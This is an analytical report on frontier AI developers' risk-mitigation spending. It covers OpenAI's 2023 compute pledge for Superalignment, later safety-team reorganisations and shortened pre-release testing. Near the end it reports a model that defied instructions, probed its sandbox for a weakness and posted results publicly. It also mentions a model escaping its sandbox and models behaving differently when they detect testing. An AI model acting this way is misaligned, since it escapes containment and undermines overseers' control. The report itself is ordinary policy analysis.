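# AI companies' spending on risk mitigation: reported declines and whether safety standards can hold on smaller budgets

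## What counts as spending on risk mitigation, and when a smaller budget can meet the same standard

Risk mitigation spending is the money, staff time and computing power that a company uses to find, prevent or limit harm from its AI systems. It matters most at frontier developers, which train some of the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Press reports in recent years have described unmet promises of computing power, dissolved safety teams, shorter testing and staff cuts at several of them, while the companies say that their safety standards have stayed the same or risen. These accounts can both be true, depending on what the money bought and exactly what the company had promised.

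Many of the promises are in a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections each one requires. Sixteen developers agreed to publish such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies published or updated one during 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. For instance, if tests show that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the company will add stronger security, limits on access and real-time monitoring. At the time of that review, OpenAI's framework required security controls and safeguards for a model with "High" capability, and a halt to further development for a "Critical" one until the protections met a stricter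 standard.

### Five kinds of spending

Safety research is work on understanding models and making them behave as intended. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's outputs from its internal circuits. Most of the cost comes at the start, and rivals can use the published results for free, so Trout (2025) suspects in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that companies do too little exploratory safety research.

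Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. It includes red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as attackers. Companies have to pay for this testing again with every new model. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

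Safeguards are protections on a model in use, such as filters, access limits or monitoring, and their running cost tends to grow with the number of users. They use compute, the computing power that companies need to train, study and run AI models. In August 2026, OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). At companies that also run social networks, spending on safeguards includes trust and safety, meaning the staff and systems that enforce a service's rules against harmful content and conduct.

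Security spending pays for measures that protect a model from theft and keep it inside its test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company uses sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, then adds alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff start using a model, and protections against large-scale misuse when it releases the model publicly.

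The last kind is governance staff, meaning risk officers, internal auditors and the people who document decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover what companies wrote down, so a company could employ internal auditors and still score zero on that criterion.

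People disagree about the limits of what counts as spending on risk mitigation, and training on human feedback is the standard example. Raters compare or score a model's answers, and the company then trains the model to produce more of what they preferred. A model trained this way is more likely to refuse a dangerous request. It is also more helpful, more polite and better at following instructions, which makes it easier to sell. Trout classes the technique and its descendants as incremental safety research, and adds that safety investment in general is hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Work on "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact, also serves both purposes, because it prevents accidents and the company that solved the problem would win customers.

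One way to decide what counts as risk mitigation is to ask whether a company would pay for the work anyway. It probably would pay to prevent frequent, visible failures, because customers complain and leave. Preventing rare catastrophes brings little commercial reward, and Trout argues that companies underspend on it. Part of the evidence is a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey measures opinion, though, and Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, is arguing for compulsory insurance. A definition limited to catastrophic risk would also exclude a lot of work that protects people now. No neutral definition exists, so it is useful to ask what any published figure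 includes and whether the company counted the same things the year before.

### Five measures, and how each can mislead

Dollar spending, the obvious measure, can rise with salaries or chip prices even when a company does no more work. It also doesn't account for how large the task was.

The safety share adjusts for a company's size by dividing risk mitigation spending by a stated total, such as all research spending or all compute. This share can fall even as spending rises. For example, a hypothetical company might spend 5 percent of a $10 billion research budget on risk mitigation, or $500 million, and some years later spend 2 percent of $40 billion, or $800 million. Its safety share would have fallen by 60 percent while its spending rose by 60 percent. Reports that the company had more than halved its commitment to safety and that it had made a record investment could both be accurate,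 because they use different measures.

Whether the share or the dollar amount is the better guide depends on what drives the need for spending. If each new model brings new dangers to test for, the need grows with the research programme, and the share is the better guide. The dollar amount is enough for tasks that stay about the same size however large the company becomes, such as writing a policy on who may approve a release. The comparison also depends on what counts as risk mitigation. Suppose $300 million of the original $500 million paid for training on human feedback. Leaving that out gives $200 million, or 2 percent. If the later figure of 2 percent also leaves it out, the share did not fall.

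Safety's reported share also depends on which total it is measured against. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If such a company has 100 units of compute, with 50 for customers, 40 for capability research and 10 for safety, then safety gets 10 percent of all compute and 20 percent of research compute. If the customers' portion doubles and nothing else changes, safety falls to under 7 percent of all compute but stays at 20 percent of research compute. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute raises the question of which total the percentage referred to.

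In Gan's model, the same amount of safety compute can also have different effects depending on where it comes from, and safety's share of compute doesn't reflect this difference. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, whereas taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models.

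Headcount is easier to observe from outside, since job titles are often public. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated in March 2026 that the industry's safety-focused staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. But a count based on titles leaves out engineers who spend half the week on safeguards, and reorganisations distort it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026. After such a merger, a count of people in a separate safety department would fall even if they all kept doing the same work. The count would also stay the same if people kept their safety titles but had less time for safety because of product work.

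Compute is closer to what limits much technical research, but outsiders can seldom see how much is used for safety. Even estimates of companies' total compute are partly guesswork. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but Epoch AI, the research group that published it, was less certain about Anthropic. Any error in the total carries over to estimates of the share used for safety. Efficiency gains also make the figures harder to interpret, because a better-designed monitor does the same job on fewer chips, and the drop in compute then looks like a cut.

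The last of the five is testing time, the days or weeks that evaluators have with a model before release. Automation lets evaluators run more tests per day, so they can test as much in a shorter period. A long period reveals little if they have poor access to the model. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and can behave differently in each, so extra days of the same tests may reveal less than they once did.

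Where a company discloses none of these, outsiders use an observable proxy for the undisclosed figure. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a study on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications into safety, capabilities and other. The study warns readers to discount the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two companies, because adding a paper to an index differs from putting a post on the company's front page.

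### Input measures and outcome standards

All five are input measures, meaning they record what goes into safety work. An outcome standard commits a company to a result, whatever it costs. Stelling and colleagues describe a demanding form in which a company pairs two measurable thresholds, one for risk (such as how much a model improves a novice's score on a weapons-related task) and one for protection (such as how long expert attackers need to get past the filter). If a model crosses the risk threshold, the company must meet the protection threshold or pause development or deployment. A company that meets the protection threshold at half the previous cost still fully meets the standard.

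Few published promises are that exact. Overall scores in the same study ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the threshold relied on a word like "severe" with no measurable condition. Commitments about the largest decisions, including whether to pause, often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate." The criteria are strict because they come from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of practice, but a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. If an outcome standard is vague, neither the company nor outsiders can establish whether it was still met after a budget cut.

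Promising inputs such as staff or compute is useful partly because such a promise is easier to check than a promise of safety. It also suits research, because a company can commit resources to a problem without knowing whether it will solve it. However, a company can spend the promised sum badly and still comply, and a fixed sum gives it no reason to find a cheaper method.

### The consistency test

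A company may cut its spending, as measured in one of the five ways, and say that its standard is unchanged. Four explanations would make that claim consistent with the cut, and three findings would show that it is not.

| What happened | Can the standard be unchanged? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit costs fell | Yes | Cost per test or per filtered conversation before and after, at equal performance |
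| The work moved to another budget | Yes | The same tasks on another team's books, with staff, compute and authority intact |
| One-off costs ended | Yes | A finished project, such as a secure facility or a testing system, and money still set aside to run it |
| Earlier spending was wasteful | Yes | Steady results after the cut, on tests that the company did not change in the meantime |
| The standard itself promised inputs | No | The wording of the promise beside records of what the company allocated |
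| Risk grew faster than efficiency | No | Dangerous capabilities, users or incidents rising faster than the cost of protection falls |
| Results got worse | No | More successful attacks, more incidents or skipped tests, counted the same way in both periods |

The budget that a standard requires is the amount of protective work multiplied by the cost of each unit, so a rise or fall in the budget doesn't by itself show whether a company meets the standard. If $500 million was exactly enough for the invented company in its first year, and unit costs then halve while the work triples, the company needs $750 million. Its $800 million is enough, even though the safety share fell by 60 percent. If the work quadruples instead, the company needs $1 billion and is $200 million short, despite record spending.

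Lower unit costs are the easiest of the four explanations to check, because a company can publish cost and performance figures together. The clearest example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters that became much cheaper to run.

A claim that work has moved is harder to judge from outside. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026; OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Settling such a disagreement requires knowing who now runs the evaluations, how much compute they have, and whether they can still delay a release. Evaluators can lose authority even if their budget stays level, for instance if they start reporting to the executive whose models they test.

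Spending more on safety early and less later may be good planning, because what a company learns from early safety research can be used for every later model. In Gan's baseline case, when the extra safety compute comes from customers, the best plan starts with a higher ratio of safety compute to customer compute and lets it fall over time. A company following that plan would therefore report a falling ratio even though nothing was wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to recurring costs, such as testing each new model, and a company that relies on it should be able to name the project that ended.

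The easiest way for a company to explain a cut in risk mitigation spending is to say the money was being wasted, but this is also the hardest explanation to prove. If a company stopped testing its models for biological weapons risks, it would probably see no attack for years. That would show very little about whether the testing was needed, because such attacks are rare. For common harms such as fraud or abusive content, a year of steady figures after a cut is decent evidence that the spending was unnecessary. For catastrophic harms, the evidence has to come from deliberately attacking the safeguards to test them.

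If a company reports fewer problems after cutting its testing, the model may be safer or the search may have been less thorough. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low, and that testers are especially likely to miss flaws when they have limited access or resources. The clearest way to tell is to have an outside team run the same attack with the same effort before and after the cut.

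All of this assumes that the standard has not changed. Stelling and colleagues found revisions in which companies had made commitments weaker or less specific, often without logging the changes or giving a reason. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) covered an outside review that similarly found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Both findings concern wording, and neither shows that money was the motive. The first step in any case is therefore to compare the text of the commitment before and after the budget cut, because a company can easily meet a lowered standard with less money.

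### Direct reports of a fall

There is almost no direct evidence that any frontier developer spent less on safety in one year than in the year before. No audited yearly figures are known for any of them, and company accounts don't list safety spending separately. The closest thing to a direct report is a Chinese article published on 4 December by 数码风物志 (2026), *OpenAI连安全投入都要砍，AI失控的风险会不会更高？*, whose title asks whether the risk of losing control of AI will grow if OpenAI cuts even its safety spending. It repeats talk of cuts and gives figures for OpenAI's fundraising and cash use, but it gives none for safety spending and says that no official data confirm a reduction. Its publisher labels it as AI-generated, and it carries no weight as evidence.

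In a general business survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 41 percent of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. These are mostly companies that use AI rather than develop it, and the figures are expectations for a single year, so they do not show whether AI developers have cut their spending on risk mitigation.

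The most recent specific reports about OpenAI suggest more spending on safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the company paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. The monitoring with the 20 percent overhead dates from the same month. Neither report includes a total for 2026 or 2025, so it is unknown whether OpenAI's overall safety spending rose or fell.

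## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

The most specific figure available for OpenAI's safety spending comes from a pledge. On 5 July 2023 the company announced Superalignment, a research team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, the team aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years.

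OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, in different terms. The summary mentions a new team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". A later passage repeats the percentage, adds the words "over the next four years" and gives the purpose as superintelligence alignment. Superintelligence here means a hypothetical AI system vastly smarter than people, and alignment means making it follow human intent.

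The research plan depended on this compute because the team hoped to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at enormous scale on the alignment problem. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same month, Filan (2023) asked why the figure was 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike answered that it had to be large enough to show OpenAI was serious, but people would doubt a much larger figure because the company also needed compute to train leading models.

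### Three readings of the promise

If the pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, OpenAI had to set aside a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023 and keep that amount available until July 2027. Leike told Filan that "secured" covered everything the company could already use plus everything it had ordered. Later purchases would not count, so the amount would stay the same as OpenAI grew.

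If the 20 percent was a four-year total, OpenAI had to provide a fifth of one year's use of that compute, spread over the four years however it liked. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for *Fortune*, cited a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. According to this person, it might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

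On a running-share reading, OpenAI owed a fifth of all its compute at any given time, including later purchases. This reading requires by far the most compute because, as Gan points out, a constant share of a growing stock is a growing amount. The words "secured to date" count against it. When Filan asked whether the team would keep roughly the same proportion as new compute arrived, Leike did not promise that it would. He said the team might need much less than the pledged amount, or might need more and have to ask for it.

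Many people nevertheless understood the pledge as a continuing share of OpenAI's compute. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introduced his 2023 interview with Leike by saying that OpenAI was giving the project over 20 percent of its computational resources. Five US senators also left out the words "secured to date" a year later, when they asked in a letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent" of its computing resources to safety research.

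### How much compute a fifth was

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides estimates that give rough numbers for each reading. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to work out which chips OpenAI had probably added each year, then converted their output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. It estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years.

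The table applies the three readings to those estimates, with the stock at the end of 2023 as a proxy for the compute "secured to date". The amounts are in H100-equivalents, and the percentages are shares of OpenAI's total compute at the time.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1,743,000 |
| Owed as a fixed stock | 20,600 (20%) | 20,600 (5.3%) | 20,600 (1.2%) |
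| Owed as a four-year total, spread evenly | 5,150 (5%) | 5,150 (1.3%) | 5,150 (0.3%) |
| Owed as a running share | 20,600 (20%) | 77,200 (20%) | 348,600 (20%) |

By the end of 2025, a pledge of 20 percent of OpenAI's current compute would have required about 17 times as much compute as a pledge of 20 percent of what it had secured in 2023. The 2023 amount would have fallen to 1.2 percent of the company's compute even if OpenAI had kept every promised chip on safety work. In 2023, Wiblin told Leike that some people had pointed out that the pledge might end up small next to all future compute. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier investment in alignment, and that the pledge was far more than a threefold increase on that.

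These figures are rough. The earliest estimate is for December 2023, almost six months after the pledge. OpenAI probably had fewer chips running in July, which would make the pledged fifth smaller, but Leike's definition also included chips on order, which would make it larger. If those orders covered everything OpenAI was running by the end of 2024, the fifth would be 77,200 H100-equivalents, still only 4.4 percent of the company's compute a year later.

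The estimates also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way in OpenAI's power figures. That is a quarter of the 2023 total, and rounding alone could put the fifth anywhere from about 15,000 to 26,000 H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024, a second method based on cloud spending gives a total about a third higher. For the end of 2025, the 90 percent interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. With any of these numbers, a fixed amount of compute still becomes a small share of the total within two and a half years.

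OpenAI pledged a share of all the compute it had secured, including the chips that serve customers, so its total compute is the right basis for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the company divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research, so the fixed stock would have been about 2.4 percent of research compute that year.

### Reports on what the team received

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote on X that over the previous few months the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". The posts that Kahn quotes contain no figure.

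Kahn published a fuller account four days later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that the team never received close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

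The sources disagreed about when the problem began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge. A shortage that began in November would suggest that internal politics was the cause.

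Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the equity of former staff who criticised it. Saunders (2024), a former employee, gave a similar account under his own name in testimony to the US Senate that September. He said the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed".

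The first specific figure appeared in April 2026, in a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said its actual resources were between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

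Farrow and Marantz give no dates for the 1 to 2 percent in that passage, and the dates matter a lot. At the end of 2025, 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute was between 17,000 and 35,000 H100-equivalents, about what a fixed stock required. But the team existed only from July 2023 to May 2024. At the end of 2023, 1 to 2 percent was between 1,000 and 2,100 H100-equivalents, or at most a tenth of the fixed stock. Even in late 2024, the fixed stock would have been 5.3 percent of OpenAI's much larger fleet. If the four people were counting chips, the team's share of actual computing output was probably even lower, since older chips are slower.

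### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike's posts, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". According to Kahn, the approach they described put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Kahn does not quote them on compute.

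OpenAI gave a direct answer only after the senators wrote in July 2024 to ask what steps it was taking to provide the 20 percent and, if it did not plan to, what percentage safety research was getting. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. In the letter, Kwon still limited the promise to compute that the company "had secured" by July 2023, and he said it had always applied to safety work across the company, not to a specific team. Altman made the same promise on X, and PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access to Future Foundational AI* (2024) gives the figure as "at least 20%" for company-wide safety efforts. None of these reports includes a figure for the compute OpenAI had allocated so far.

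Kwon was partly right about the team. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI called Superalignment its chief research bet but expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team good at scaling up methods might end up using a lot of it.

The 2024 version also widened the purpose. The 2023 pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. "Company-wide safety efforts" could include all of that work, so OpenAI could arguably count a filter on a current product towards the 2024 version but not the 2023 one. Altman later used even looser language. According to Tech Brew, he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects,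 or at least safety-adjacent projects".

### Whether OpenAI broke the pledge

OpenAI pledged a set share of its compute, so greater efficiency cannot excuse a shortfall. If the team had found a way to do the same research with a tenth of the chips, OpenAI would still have had to provide the full 20 percent.

The missing compute may have gone to superintelligence alignment work in other teams, but OpenAI has published no figures showing this. If the pledge is measured against a fixed stock of compute at the end of 2023, those teams would have needed at least nine times as much as the Superalignment team received. It would be odd for OpenAI to give them that much while refusing requests from the team that led the work.

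Timing is a better defence, because a slow start would have been sensible. Leike said in 2023 that the team still had a lot to learn about using the compute wisely, and he told Wiblin that none of its methods was really ready to run at scale. If the pledge was a four-year total with most of it due at the end, 1 or 2 percent a year was on schedule, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide the remaining 14 to 17 percent. It could easily do so, since the whole four-year total equals 20,600 H100s running for one year, which its late-2025 fleet could supply in under five days.

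The accounts from inside the company don't fit a planned slow start very well, though. The team asked for more compute and senior managers refused. In the *New Yorker* account, Murati told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic, not that he should wait for a later year.

OpenAI's pledge is most naturally read as promising a fixed stock of compute, which is also the reading closest to Leike's explanation. If that is what OpenAI meant, the evidence of a breach is strong, although most of it comes from anonymous people in or around a single team. If OpenAI instead meant a four-year total, nobody can prove a breach before July 2027. The dispute remains unresolved in large part because OpenAI did not specify a schedule.

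None of this shows that OpenAI's spending on alignment fell. Leike said the pledge was more than three times what the company had been investing, which would mean alignment had previously received less than about 7 percent of the same base. The 1 to 2 percent that the team reportedly received could be more or less than that earlier amount, so OpenAI may have increased its spending and still provided far less than it promised.

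The pledge would have been much easier to check if it had specified a number of chips, a start date and the work that counted. Defining that work would have been the hardest part. Gan notes that telling safety research from capability research is harder than detecting and measuring compute, a difficulty that would also affect later proposals for minimum safety shares. Leike expected much of the team's work to look like ordinary machine-learning engineering, with researchers running experiments and studying the results, so even complete records of chip use might not have shown how much of it was for safety.

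## OpenAI's safety teams and testing time, 2024 to 2026

The Superalignment team, for which OpenAI made its compute pledge, lasted ten months. Over the next two years, the company closed two more teams that worked on the long-term effects of AI and moved its safety staff under a research executive. It also disbanded a fourth team, according to a report that it disputes. Testers meanwhile said they were getting far less time with new models before release. The closures and shorter tests don't prove that spending fell, because the work may have moved or become more efficient.

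### Three team closures

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm and set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Two weeks after the resignations, Holmes wrote in *The Information* that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority, partly because it appeared to give Altman more direct power.

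The only known staff figure from that period comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April. He told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, and that only about 16 of them were left. That is a fall of almost half within a year. This is one former employee's estimate, and it counts only who remained of the original group, not anyone OpenAI had hired since. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up", not as a round of job cuts. The loss of experienced staff doesn't show that OpenAI reduced the budget for their work.

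OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team was closer to a policy group than a testing group, and advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, the team's economists moved to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and OpenAI divided the others among existing teams. Fortune (2024) noted that week that Brundage did not specify what the others would do, so it is unclear whether the policy advice continued. No figure for the team's size or budget is public.

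The third team, Mission Alignment, was created in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and transferred its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI confirmed that the members had new roles, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). Joshua Achiam, the team's former leader, became "chief futurist" and resigned that summer.

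Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment, though some coverage called it the successor. Superalignment was a technical research programme that had been promised enormous computing power, while Mission Alignment was seven people working on the company's mission. Moving those seven people would barely change the safety budget of a company with thousands of employees, but it could still reduce attention to the mission if nobody else had the job of asking whether decisions fitted it.

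In all three cases OpenAI transferred staff and did not announce layoffs. None of the reports covers the transferred staff for long enough to show how much time they still spent on safety.

### A new reporting line for safety staff

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left. His responsibilities had included the tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, under Glaese.

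Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Earlier involvement has a practical advantage because researchers can change a model's training much more easily at the start than in the week before release. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a launch.

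The board provides a check outside that reporting line. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, considers this encouraging. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. It therefore probably depends heavily on what OpenAI's safety teams choose to report, so those teams' independence matters more.

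Several other senior people left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there for less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. It also cites a *Wired* report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. Such changes can slow work without reducing the budget. OpenAI was also losing commercial executives that summer.

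### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its duties to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company described the change as streamlining, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

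On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe different leaders for different risks, and TNW notes that this is not in dispute. They differ over whether those leaders and their staff still form one team. Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, left that role after about five months to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI's statement named Jain as the person in charge but did not name a new head of Preparedness.

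Neither account gives a staff count or a budget, and TNW reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Even if the *Financial Times* report is entirely right, it describes a reorganisation and doesn't establish a cut. Specialists who sit with the engineers may find problems sooner, but coordination may suffer, with nobody looking at how a model's abilities combine.

The dispute also doesn't settle who can stop a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework, a separate Safety Advisory Group is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Moving the testers doesn't remove that group's authority. OpenAI made such a decision about an upcoming model, Astra, on 6 August, about a week after the reported breakup. That is some evidence that the process still worked, although Astra was unusually prominent and the company was already dealing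 with a serious incident. A decision to delay a less prominent model would be stronger evidence.

### From months of testing to days

Reports about testing time come closer to showing an actual reduction. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently had only days to evaluate new models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. It also repeated a claim by some researchers that OpenAI was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reported that the tests had also become less thorough, with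 less time and fewer resources.

These summaries all rely on the same newspaper article, so they count as one piece of evidence. Eight sources is a substantial number, but they were anonymous, and the claim about resources included no figure. The article also compares one model's long test with the shortest of the later tests. Yearly averages would be more informative, but OpenAI has not published them.

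OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and therefore shorter. Efficiency may explain the time saved, but outsiders can't tell how much of it without seeing how many serious flaws the old and new methods each find in the same model. Automation also helps less with experiments on people, such as testing whether novices can complete a laboratory task with a model's help, because the participants still need time to do the work.

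More frequent releases make the time spent on each model harder to interpret. Gizmodo reported that Chen linked the July 2026 reorganisation to growing demands on safety as training got faster and release cycles much shorter. A company that once released one model a year and tested it for 26 weeks would spend the same total time on testing if it now released 13 a year and tested each for two weeks. That total may be enough if most releases are small updates to a model testers already know well. But if each release brings new abilities, the company is doing much less testing relative to the risk.

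Four days after the *Financial Times* article, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gave a very different account of outside testing. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on GPT-4o, with access to versions of it for "several months" before launch. This doesn't contradict the newspaper, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the complaints concerned later models. The testers also spent some of those months on early versions with incomplete safeguards, so they had less time with the model that the public received.

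OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, wrote that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time and only with simple supporting software. Better software might have improved the model's performance, so METR's results could have understated o3's abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, but its announcement did not say how long they would have.

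Google faced a related complaint over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available in March 2025 and about three weeks later published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Critics found the card sparse and said that Google had broken its promises to be open about testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter. Google had labelled the March version experimental and said that it had tested the model for safety. The delay meant that the public was using the model before outsiders could examine the test results, but it is not evidence that Google tested for less time.

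### Failures that the tests missed

A longer test helps only if it can reveal the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on hard problems by itself for very long periods. OpenAI let some employees use the model under monitoring, and it then behaved in ways that the standard evaluations had not caught.

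In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

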